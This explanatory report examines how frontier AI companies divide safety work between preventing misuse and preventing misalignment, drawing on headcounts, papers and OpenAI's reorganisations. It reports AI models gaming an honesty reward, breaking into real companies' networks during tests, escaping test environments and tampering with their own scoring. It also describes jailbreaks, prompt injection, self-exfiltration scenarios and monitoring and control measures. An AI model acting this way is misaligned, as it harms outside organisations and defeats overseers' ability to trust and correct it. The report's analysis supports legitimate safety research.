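# How frontier AI safety effort is divided between preventing misuse and preventing misalignment

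## Two kinds of risk and the teams that work on them

The best-known frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three employ people to keep those systems from causing a catastrophe, and most of that work deals with either misuse or misalignment. Misuse is a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, for example to build a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers and users did not intend. At its worst, misalignment could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or shut down an AI system. Most laws that deal with severe misalignment use the term "loss of control".

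Companies have to divide limited staff, money and computing power between the two risks. So do the government institutes that test advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### Who the adversary is

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sorts risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because defences against a hostile person differ a good deal from defences against a hostile machine. In misuse, the adversary is a person outside the company who instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, while in misalignment it is the AI system itself, which "knowingly" causes harm that the developer did not intend.

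Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" loosely, to mean that the cause of the harm lies in the system or its training, and not in outside circumstances about which the system had no information. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral but has not mentioned it, the chatbot has made a mistake. A chatbot that agrees with whatever opinion the user states, because human raters rewarded agreement during training, is misaligned, if only slightly. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle them. They also set aside what they call structural risks, which are harms that arise from many people and systems interacting, with no single one at fault.

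Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage operator who used Claude models against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the operator's malware and, if so, rebuilt it. This is a plain case of misuse because Claude did what the operator wanted and the bad intent was entirely human.

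Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an example of misalignment from February 2026. During training, a new model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It also added many disclaimers to its answers, which raised its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Nobody had asked for this behaviour, so Anthropic could not stop it by banning a user. Instead, it discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

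Some cases are harder to classify, such as when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, breaks into a real company's network although nobody asked it to. Claude models did this to three organisations during security tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). This looks like misuse, because cyberattacks are the standard example, but there is no malicious user. It is misalignment if training made the agent pursue its goal despite signs that the target was real, and a mistake if the agent had no way to tell. A filter built to stop criminals might have blocked the attack whatever its cause.

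Misuse and misalignment can also combine in other ways. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help copy it off the company's computers. An outsider can also hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read, causing a well-behaved agent to act against its user.

### What a safeguards team does

Safeguards are measures, such as refusals, classifiers, account checks and bans, that stop people from getting dangerous help from a model. To decide what to block, the people who build safeguards begin with threat modelling. They work out who might attack, what that person can already do alone, and which step towards severe harm the model would make easier.

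Classifiers do much of the blocking. A classifier is a separate model that reads an AI system's inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous content. Anthropic runs classifiers in real time on its released models to block requests for malware, among other things. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes a routine in which automatic rules act on accounts that cross certain thresholds, human reviewers decide edge cases, and enforcement staff regularly audit the classifiers. All this is a form of monitoring, the automated or human review of what users ask or what an AI agent does, to catch harmful behaviour. Some customers have good reasons to want answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic vets these customers by hand, checking whether the organisation is legitimate and how well it protects its information.

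In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, a little over one for every ten appeals. These totals are a poor guide to catastrophic risk because they cover every breach of the company's terms, including use from countries it does not serve. When Anthropic studied malicious cyber activity over the year to March 2026, it analysed 832 banned accounts. There may have been more such accounts, but the size of the difference suggests that much of the enforcement is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

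Investigators examine serious cases one at a time, and intent can be very hard to judge. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse included five cases of research that could support biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and the company did not claim that any of them meant harm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

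Safeguards staff also test their own defences by attacking them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many dangerous requests. Shah and colleagues propose giving testers an unfair advantage, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than an employee with limited time. They also propose keeping the testers separate from the people who built the defences, so that the two groups do not overlook the same weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for new ones.

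Nearly all of this depends on the company running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot monitor those copies or ban their users.

### What an alignment team does

Alignment research is work to make AI systems act as intended and to check whether they do. Part of this work is on training methods. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This works badly when people cannot tell good answers from bad ones that look good. One possible remedy is to have two copies of the model debate before a human judge, with each trained to point out flaws in the other's answer, in the hope of revealing errors the judge would have missed.

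The daily work can be as mundane as checking practice tasks for flaws. Companies train models on many automatically scored tasks, and a task with a loophole teaches the model to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

Interpretability is the attempt to understand what goes on inside a model. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes an experiment in which Templeton and colleagues found where a language model stores ideas such as deception and unsafe code, and changed its behaviour by strengthening or weakening those ideas. It is much less certain that interpretability can expose a model that only appears aligned, and Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it could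 not yet do so. By August 2026 Anthropic was trying to use it to learn whether its models, which had broken into real systems, had registered that those systems were real.

Alignment researchers also test how models behave, sometimes by deliberately training one that behaves badly. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real practice tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked outside companies and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before that training nor several of the company's public models behaved nearly as badly. This is fairly good evidence that cheating in training can cause much worse behaviour elsewhere, although Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause.

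Some researchers assume that alignment will partly fail and plan for that. Their field, AI control, treats the model as an untrusted insider, giving it narrow permissions and monitoring it closely. Some techniques serve both control and misuse prevention, but AISI warns in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that misuse safeguards are not designed to withstand a misaligned AI that deliberately subverts them. AISI accordingly has a Safeguards Analysis team for misuse and separate Control and Alignment teams for loss of control. Whether any division of effort is a good one depends heavily on transfer, the degree to which work against one kind of risk also reduces the other.

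### Where dangerous capability evaluation belongs

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could give substantial help with severe harm, such as a cyberattack. Researchers give the model tasks that approximate the harmful activity and compare its score with a threshold. The company then applies its frontier safety framework, a published policy that specifies which capabilities require which protections.

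A capability test covers both misuse and misalignment as long as the model scores low, because a model that cannot plan a serious cyberattack cannot plan one for a criminal or on its own initiative. Some tests, such as whether a model can copy itself to a new server, are more relevant to escape from human oversight than to crime.

Once a model scores high on a capability test, the test is much less useful against misalignment. The company knows which ability it has to keep from outsiders to prevent misuse, but it needs a different test to learn whether the model tends to use that ability in ways nobody intended. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), which argues for more capability testing, concedes that such tests alone may give little insight into a deceptive model. So it seems wrong to count capability evaluation wholly as misuse work or wholly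 as misalignment work, and anyone who counts safety work has to make a somewhat arbitrary choice about it.

### Five ways to measure effort

"Effort" can mean staff, money, computing power, publications or the attention of leaders. They can give opposite answers about the same company.

A hypothetical company has 90 people working on safeguards and 30 on alignment. The alignment researchers publish 20 papers in a year. The safeguards staff publish two, because they spend their days on enforcement and because a detailed paper on a filter would help people get round it. Misuse therefore gets three quarters of the effort when measured by headcount, but about a tenth when measured by papers. If the company's traffic then doubles, the computing power it uses to run its misuse classifiers roughly doubles too, even though no one has decided that misuse matters more.

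Real publication counts show a similar tilt. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Fifty dealt with human feedback or interpretability. Only ten dealt with robustness, the category that includes resistance to jailbreaks, and Delaney and colleagues warn that companies are especially likely to keep such work private. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, drew on 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities, up to March 2025, and found just four on moderation and filtering. Yet when companies told the public about risks, Strauss and colleagues observe, they talked almost exclusively about malicious use. (The four papers are a count. The remark about disclosures rests on a handful of documents.)

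Headcounts are also hard to interpret because some people do both jobs. Anthropic set up a Safeguards Research Team in 2025 to work on jailbreaks and monitoring for misalignment, so a count by team name would put all of its members under misuse. Figures for spending and computing power would probably be more informative, but outsiders rarely see them. Anthropic's long August 2026 account of its alignment and security work gives no budget or share of computing power for either.

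Leaders show their priorities most clearly by what they are willing to interrupt. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training to work on safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work, so a staff count in March or August could miss the change entirely. The effort is also hard to classify as preventing either misuse or misalignment, since the same security work protects against people stealing the model and against models breaking out.

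### Two claims to test

One claim is that misuse work gets more than its share because laws and customers reward it. Delaney and colleagues name three incentives for companies to do safety research: reputation, regulation and usefulness to the product. All three are weak for research on whether AI systems seek power, because the danger lies mostly in the future, rules against it are hard to write when many ways of gaining power are legal, and a fix might make the product less useful. Misuse can cause a scandal immediately, for example when a chatbot gives a stranger instructions for a weapon.

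But some incentives favour alignment work. Human feedback began as a safety technique and became popular largely because it makes models more helpful, and a customer who hands an agent real work has good reason to want it to act as intended. Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial motives, together with a philosophy centred on existential risk, have drawn company research towards alignment and away from the problems of products already in use. A fair share of effort for each risk depends on how likely and how bad it is, how much one more researcher would help, and what everybody else is already doing.

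The other claim is that an emphasis on misuse is justified. Misuse is already happening, as the espionage case shows, and real attackers test safeguards every day, so the builders soon learn what fails. If much of this work transfers to misalignment, it also gives some protection against misaligned systems. If little of it does, AISI's warning applies, and companies may have good defences against criminals but weak ones against their own models. Both claims could be true, since a company might put most of its effort into misuse for purely commercial reasons and still be right to do so.

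## Outside counts of safety staff at AI companies

AI companies rarely say how many people they employ to work on misuse or on misalignment, so outsiders have tried to find out from job postings, questionnaires and published papers. Some of these attempts suggest how small the total is, and a few contain clues about the split, but none gives a reliable ratio of safeguards staff to alignment staff.

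### The 3.4% estimate

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made the most direct attempt at a count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), where she wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned online summary of the column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (3.4%) work full-time on safety.

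Olson calls this a rough estimate, and according to Mentat the column does not disclose the counting method or define a safety role. The definition could change the count considerably, because alignment researchers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, account enforcement staff and policy staff could all count as working on safety. Olson's stated worries include factual errors and harm to users' mental health, so the 373 may include people who work on neither misuse nor misalignment. Readers cannot tell from the estimate how many people work on safeguards and how many work on alignment.

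The number of safety staff also differs widely between companies. Mentat puts OpenAI's at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If those numbers come from the same tally as the total, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. Their combined figure would nearly double if it included the roughly 150 product engineers whom Anthropic reassigned that spring.

Any such percentage also goes out of date quickly. Three days after the column appeared, there were reports that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it did so without hiring more safety staff, their share of the company would fall by almost half.

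Counts of the wider field have similar problems. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* covers organisations one by one and, for those doing non-technical work, uses the author's guess at what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety. A reader objected that the count included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, and saw a case only for including all four or none. The author agreed to add more companies.

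### Job postings

Job postings are public and often describe the work in some detail, so in principle they could show the split between misuse and misalignment work better than a headcount. The research group Epoch AI collected open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and other AI developers in early March 2026. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reports that sales and related jobs made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

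Denain and Hutcheson's analysis of open roles has no category for safety, so it doesn't count safeguards and alignment roles separately. It does allow a loose upper limit on alignment hiring at OpenAI. They found 21 open chip design roles there and put these at 3% of the total, which implies about 700 open roles, of which about 50 would be in research. If OpenAI files its alignment jobs under research, it was advertising at most about 50 of them, and probably far fewer, since most AI research is not about alignment.

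No similar limit is possible for safeguards, because a company might list someone who builds classifiers under engineering, someone who reviews accounts under operations, and an expert on biological weapons under policy. A proper count would require reading every posting and sorting it by its main duties, with a separate group for jobs that serve both aims. It would also require repeating the process several times a year, because one team might be in the middle of a hiring spree during any single count.

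Even a careful count of postings would measure planned growth rather than current staff. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one posting might lead to ten hires or none. Such a count would almost miss a large alignment team that nobody leaves and would overstate the size of a safeguards team with high turnover.

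### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sent a questionnaire to nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades their safety practices partly on their answers. Five companies completed it, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

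In one question, the institute asked each company to list its technical safety teams, say whether each worked on immediate product safety or more fundamental research, and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once, under their main team. This is close to the information a real count would need.

Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number for its safety staff. It reported at least ten technical staff in its Safety Center, who work on immediate product safety such as jailbreak prevention and classifiers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named only teams or areas of work. The published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind to this question.

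Z.ai's answer suggests a team that works almost entirely on safeguards. But elsewhere in the questionnaire, Z.ai reported giving a model extra training to test how dangerous it could become in deceptive alignment and autonomy. (Deceptive alignment is when a model behaves well only to hide other aims.) So someone there does at least a little work on misalignment that the description of the Safety Center doesn't mention.

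Full answers from every company would still not have given the ratio of misuse staff to misalignment staff, because the institute divided safety work differently. It listed reinforcement learning from human feedback under immediate product safety, next to jailbreak prevention and classifiers, although human feedback is also the standard method of alignment. A company with 50 people on human feedback and 10 on classifiers would report 60 people in product safety. The question also covered only technical researchers and engineers, so it left out most of the people who review accounts and investigate abuse.

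### Outside testers and grants

In the questionnaire, the institute also asked which outside organisations had tested each company's latest model before release. OpenAI named seven that tested GPT-5.5. Six worked on cyberattacks, biological weapons or the strength of its safeguards. The seventh, Apollo Research, tested for scheming, in which a model secretly works towards its own aims. OpenAI added that METR, another evaluator, had not tested this model but was working with the company on a longer assessment that covers loss of control.

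Meta named eight organisations in its answer. Seven worked on harmful requests, jailbreaks, cybersecurity or biological risks, and Apollo Research was again the only one testing for misalignment.

This appears heavily tilted towards misuse, but it is weak evidence about overall effort. Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack also has some bearing on misalignment, and a list of testers does not show how many hours each one spent. Still, a headcount of employees would leave out all of this work.

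Grants to outside researchers lean toward alignment instead. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research that AISI created. A Google DeepMind fund distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year, and most of its listed priorities are alignment topics, such as interpretability and ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. One likely reason is that a company needs to know before a release whether criminals could abuse the product, while many alignment problems are still open research questions that suit academics.

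### Counts of published papers

Papers are easier to count than people, but most counts combine misuse and misalignment. The Future of Life Institute extended a list begun by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch. The list covers research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from either risk. For 2023 to May 2026, it includes 46 papers from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba, and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. The institute's index gives only totals, but the list is public, so someone could sort the papers by risk.

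These totals are a poor guide to staffing. Z.ai has at least ten people working on safeguards but no papers on the list. OpenAI has fewer papers than Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but if Mentat's figure of 200 is right, it probably has more safety staff than at least one of them.

Strauss and colleagues list 255 papers on safety and reliability among 1,272 papers on generative AI by companies, from January 2020 to March 2025. That is 20%, about six times the share of staff in Olson's estimate. The two figures are compatible, since most employees of an AI company never publish a paper and "reliability" includes a good deal of ordinary work on quality. But companies and their critics could each cite the figure that suits their view of how seriously companies take safety. Strauss and colleagues also sorted the papers by topic and found that company work was concentrated in alignment and in testing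 and evaluation. Testing could help prevent either misuse or misalignment, so this breakdown does not give a ratio between the two either.

Many academic counts have the same problem. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which classifies 69,290 conference papers, puts research on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in a single category. Its stated reason is that this definition has become dominant in AI developers' safety frameworks. If so, outsiders combine the two risks partly because the companies do.

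The count by Delaney and colleagues comes closest to separating work on misuse from work on misalignment. If the 50 papers they counted on human feedback or interpretability are treated as alignment work, and the ten on robustness as work against misuse, alignment leads by five to one. That ratio deserves little weight, because human feedback also teaches models to refuse dangerous requests and much jailbreak research is unpublished.

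The count is also old. Delaney and colleagues found few or no papers on "model organisms" of misalignment, models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them, and did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to do this work. By 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed model organisms among the standard kinds of safety research in its index, and Anthropic had trained one, the cheating model described earlier.

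### xAI and Meta

xAI is at the bottom of every count that includes it. Its reported safety team of two or three people compares with 27 open roles for human data work, such as labelling, in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there and dropped the company from fourth place to seventh in its ranking. xAI had published a risk management framework in August 2025, with numerical thresholds for a few critical risks, but the institute found no sign of further progress on a strategy for existential safety. It also found no public plan for monitoring the models that xAI uses internally.

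xAI did not answer the questionnaire, so some of its engineers may work on refusals or filters without belonging to a safety team. With a team this small, a ratio would mean very little anyway. If two of three people worked on safeguards and one on alignment, misuse would lead by two to one, and a single transfer would reverse that.

Meta's safety staff are harder to count because Olson's estimate does not cover the company and Meta gave the institute no staff numbers. Meta did name an AI Security Team and a "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team", whose name covers both misuse and misalignment.

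Other measures put Meta well behind the three leading companies. It has nine papers on the institute's list, only one from 2025, and the institute found no Meta programme offering grants or mentoring to outside safety researchers. But Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the 2026 index, where it received credit for a more detailed safety framework and for paying outsiders who report flaws related to catastrophic risks. Its safety staff may well be small for a company of its size, but these sources do not establish that.

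### How the definition changes the ratio

Suppose an AI company has 3,000 employees (all numbers here are invented). Forty build classifiers and study jailbreaks, and 60 do alignment research. 120 review accounts and enforce the company's terms, 20 run dangerous capability evaluations, and 100 train the model on human feedback. A reasonable person counting safety staff might include or leave out each of these groups.

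| Who counts as safety staff | Misuse | Misalignment | Share of all employees | Misuse staff per misalignment staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, jailbreak and alignment staff only | 40 | 60 | 3.3% | 0.7 |
| Adding account enforcement | 160 | 60 | 7.3% | 2.7 |
| Adding capability testers, under misuse | 180 | 60 | 8.0% | 3.0 |
| Adding human feedback staff, under misalignment | 180 | 160 | 11.3% | 1.1 |

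Alignment staff outnumber misuse staff until the enforcement staff are added, which more than doubles the safety share and puts misuse ahead by nearly three to one. Adding the human feedback staff then almost eliminates that lead. Someone could cite the third row to argue that the company neglects alignment, or the first row to argue the opposite.

For a comparison of catastrophic risks, it is probably best to leave out enforcement staff who don't handle dangerous cases. If a quarter of the 120 enforcement staff handle such cases, the company has 70 people on misuse and 60 on misalignment, before classifying the capability testers and the human feedback staff. That split is close to even, compared with the ratio of 2.7 in the table.

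### What companies would have to disclose

The Future of Life Institute's question would be a good starting point because it asks companies to count each person once. It would need to divide the work by risk instead of by how soon the research might be useful. It would also need a separate category for work that helps prevent both misuse and misalignment, including capability evaluations and much of the work on human feedback, to show readers how much the ratio depends on how that work is classified.

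Companies would have to report enforcement staff separately and say roughly how many of them handle catastrophic misuse. They would also have to count contractors and outside testers, preferably by hours worked, since a company that hires a firm to look for jailbreaks may be doing as much as one that employs its own team. An average over the year would be better than a single day's figure, which could miss temporary staff moves.

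Knowing that a company has 40 people working on classifiers, for example, would not help an attacker much. Making sure companies report these numbers honestly is a harder problem, because once people compare companies by them, a company could improve its ratio by renaming a team. An outside auditor would therefore need to check a sample of the jobs against what people actually do.

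## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute no staff numbers, but journalists have covered the company's reorganisations closely since 2023. Their reports give some idea of whether work on misuse or misalignment grew or shrank each time, but rarely show by how much.

### Three teams in 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by alignment researcher Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist at the time. Their task was to find ways to control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI said it did not yet know how to keep such a system from "going rogue". The team's work was purely about preventing misalignment, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the company's computing power.

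In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

OpenAI created the Preparedness team in October 2023 to find out whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The team studied whether models could help someone develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which would be misuse. It also studied whether models could break into other systems on their own, according to famesystems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026). Most of this is dangerous capability evaluation, so it doesn't fall wholly under misuse or misalignment.

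By the end of 2023 OpenAI was replacing its trust and safety division with three teams, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would make sure models were safe to release, Superalignment would work on future systems, and Preparedness would assess the models underlying the products. This structure matched the division between misuse and misalignment fairly well. Safety Systems dealt mostly with the problems of current products, including misuse, Superalignment dealt with misalignment, and Preparedness fell between the two.

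### The 20% pledge

OpenAI promised Superalignment "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is computing power, in practice time on specialised chips.) Because the promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, it would shrink as a share of the total whenever the company bought more chips. If, hypothetically, OpenAI had ten times as much computing power by 2027, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the total.

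The Superalignment team never got close to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, even of the 2023 amount. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) attributes this to about six people who knew the team's work. They said the team's chips came from the ordinary company budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget rounds, but senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests.

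These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. But when Leike resigned, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so the evidence of a shortage is fairly strong.

It is slightly harder to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then, because one source told Kahn that the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. The team's actual share was between 1% and 2%, often on the oldest hardware, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an online summary of a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker. That is far too little on the first two readings. It roughly fits the third, but the team would then have been due at least 14% in the fourth year, and OpenAI disbanded it in the first.

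In the summer of 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the commitment on X as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. OpenAI had first made the pledge for work on misalignment. The new version is much easier to keep, because computing power spent on preventing misuse, such as running classifiers on ChatGPT's traffic, could arguably count towards it.

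### The losses of 2024

Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then told the Superalignment team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Their work would become part of OpenAI's broader research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2024).

Misalignment work lost a dedicated team and both of its leaders. One of them, Sutskever, was the only person on the team with enough influence to get it more chips, according to Kahn's sources. He had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Most of the sources said the chip shortage got worse after that episode, although one said it had existed from the start.

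Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work had to keep growing to match the stakes of each new model. They also described a shift towards much more testing of models in development and less theory about how to make future ones safe. Testing current models helps prevent misuse as well as misalignment, so this partly moved effort from long-term alignment research to work that serves both goals.

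The losses went beyond one team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 people were left of the roughly 30 who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single AI system as smart as any person. This is one former employee's estimate, with no breakdown of how many of the 30 worked on alignment. Kokotajlo did not think the departures were coordinated and described people as "individually giving up".

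Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that such departures should themselves cause alarm. It reasoned that someone who thinks AI could be deadly and works at a leading AI company has perhaps the best chance anywhere to do something about it, and would leave only if the company had clearly given up on safety.

This argument seems too strong, because people who left OpenAI could still work on alignment elsewhere. Leike went to Anthropic to do so, and John Schulman, the co-founder who had been leading OpenAI's alignment work, followed that August. Their moves suggest that they expected to achieve more there, which is still unflattering to OpenAI. The moves also mean that the industry lost less alignment research in 2024 than OpenAI did.

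In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded a second team, AGI Readiness, when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI. Brundage thought neither was, and said OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. Business Insider reported that he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and that the other members would be spread across the company. Because the team mostly gave policy advice, disbanding it had little direct effect on safeguards or alignment research, but OpenAI lost a group whose job was to assess whether its preparations were sufficient overall.

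### Mission Alignment

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, a longtime safety researcher at OpenAI. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says that the team's purpose was to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. That could mean explaining the mission to employees and the public, without doing any research on how to control an AI system. The team is easy to mistake for a replacement for Superalignment, and Gizmodo described it as what "seems to have been the successor".

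*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes a company description that sounds much more like alignment research, in which the team focused on making OpenAI's systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The team may have done some of both, but it had only seven members when OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, compared with about 25 in Superalignment at the end. Its members moved to other teams, and Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". The change probably took a little effort away from preventing misalignment and none from preventing misuse.

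### The merger of safety and research

By spring 2026, OpenAI's safety staff reported to Mark Chen, its chief research officer, and its security staff reported to Brockman. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* attributes this to The Information.

In July, Chen went further and put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, according to a memo described by Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, a report for Wired. Glaese, already a vice-president of research and the head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head, reporting to Glaese. Chen's stated reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

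Heidecke's old job included model alignment, preparedness evaluations and rule-based reward systems, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). These reward systems train a model by rewarding it for following written rules, for example about when to refuse. By 2026 the Safety Systems team was therefore working on both misuse and misalignment, and the clear division of 2023 had broken down.

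Misalignment work appeared to gain from the merger, because Glaese, the head of alignment, now ran all the safety teams, including those working on misuse. But she was also responsible for research, and alignment may have become more closely tied to producing the next model without getting any more people. Zeff mentions no change in staff numbers.

The merger also came during a run of departures. Achiam resigned after nine years at OpenAI, in the same week as Heidecke. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, also left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had gone by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. Not every departure was about safety, since senior people from sales and operations were also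 leaving as OpenAI prepared to go public.

### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* notes that this came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web, describes the Financial Times report and OpenAI's response. According to the Financial Times, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Its spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement,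 all reporting to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree less than the headlines suggest. Both describe separate leads for separate dangers, but they differ on whether those leads still form a team. One clue supports the Financial Times's account. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness only since February, moved to a different focus, according to famesystems, and OpenAI did not name a successor in its reply. If the team still exists, Jain presumably runs it along with all the other safety work.

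This dispute over a name matters because OpenAI has committed to stop developing any model that reaches the "Critical" risk level until it has specified good enough safeguards and security (Fortune, 2026). "Critical" is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety framework. In July some safety experts thought the models behind the break-in might already have reached that level. In August OpenAI wrote that its coming Astra models might have critical abilities in cybersecurity.

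Somebody has to decide whether a model is at that level, and the decision could delay the company's most important product. A separate team with its own head can more easily give an unwelcome answer than a cyber specialist whose boss reports to a vice-president of research. But a specialist who works next to the people training the model will probably see the evidence sooner.

Two of the three leads that OpenAI named cover cyber and biological risk, which are usually associated with misuse, although the break-in showed that a model can also attack networks without a criminal's help. The third covers AI self-improvement, which means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. This is of limited use to most criminals, who don't have the chips to train a frontier model. The main fear is that systems would improve faster than people could check them, and that a misaligned system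 could pass its aims on to the next one. So this is mainly work on loss of control, and it now has its own lead alongside the other two.

That is a limited gain for misalignment work. OpenAI described the subject as self-improvement "capabilities", which suggests that the alignment teams still have to find out whether a model would do AI research honestly.

### What OpenAI changed after the break-in

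The largest recent shift of effort towards misalignment may have happened without a reorganisation of teams. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published in late August 2026, OpenAI says that it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers ran smaller ones to look for evidence that the model was aligned.

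OpenAI also committed much more computing power to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's written reasoning and raises an alarm if the model seems to be planning something harmful. The company now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which a model can use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from that July. Because this work is internal and involves no outside customers who could misuse the model, the monitoring is almost entirely a defence against misalignment.

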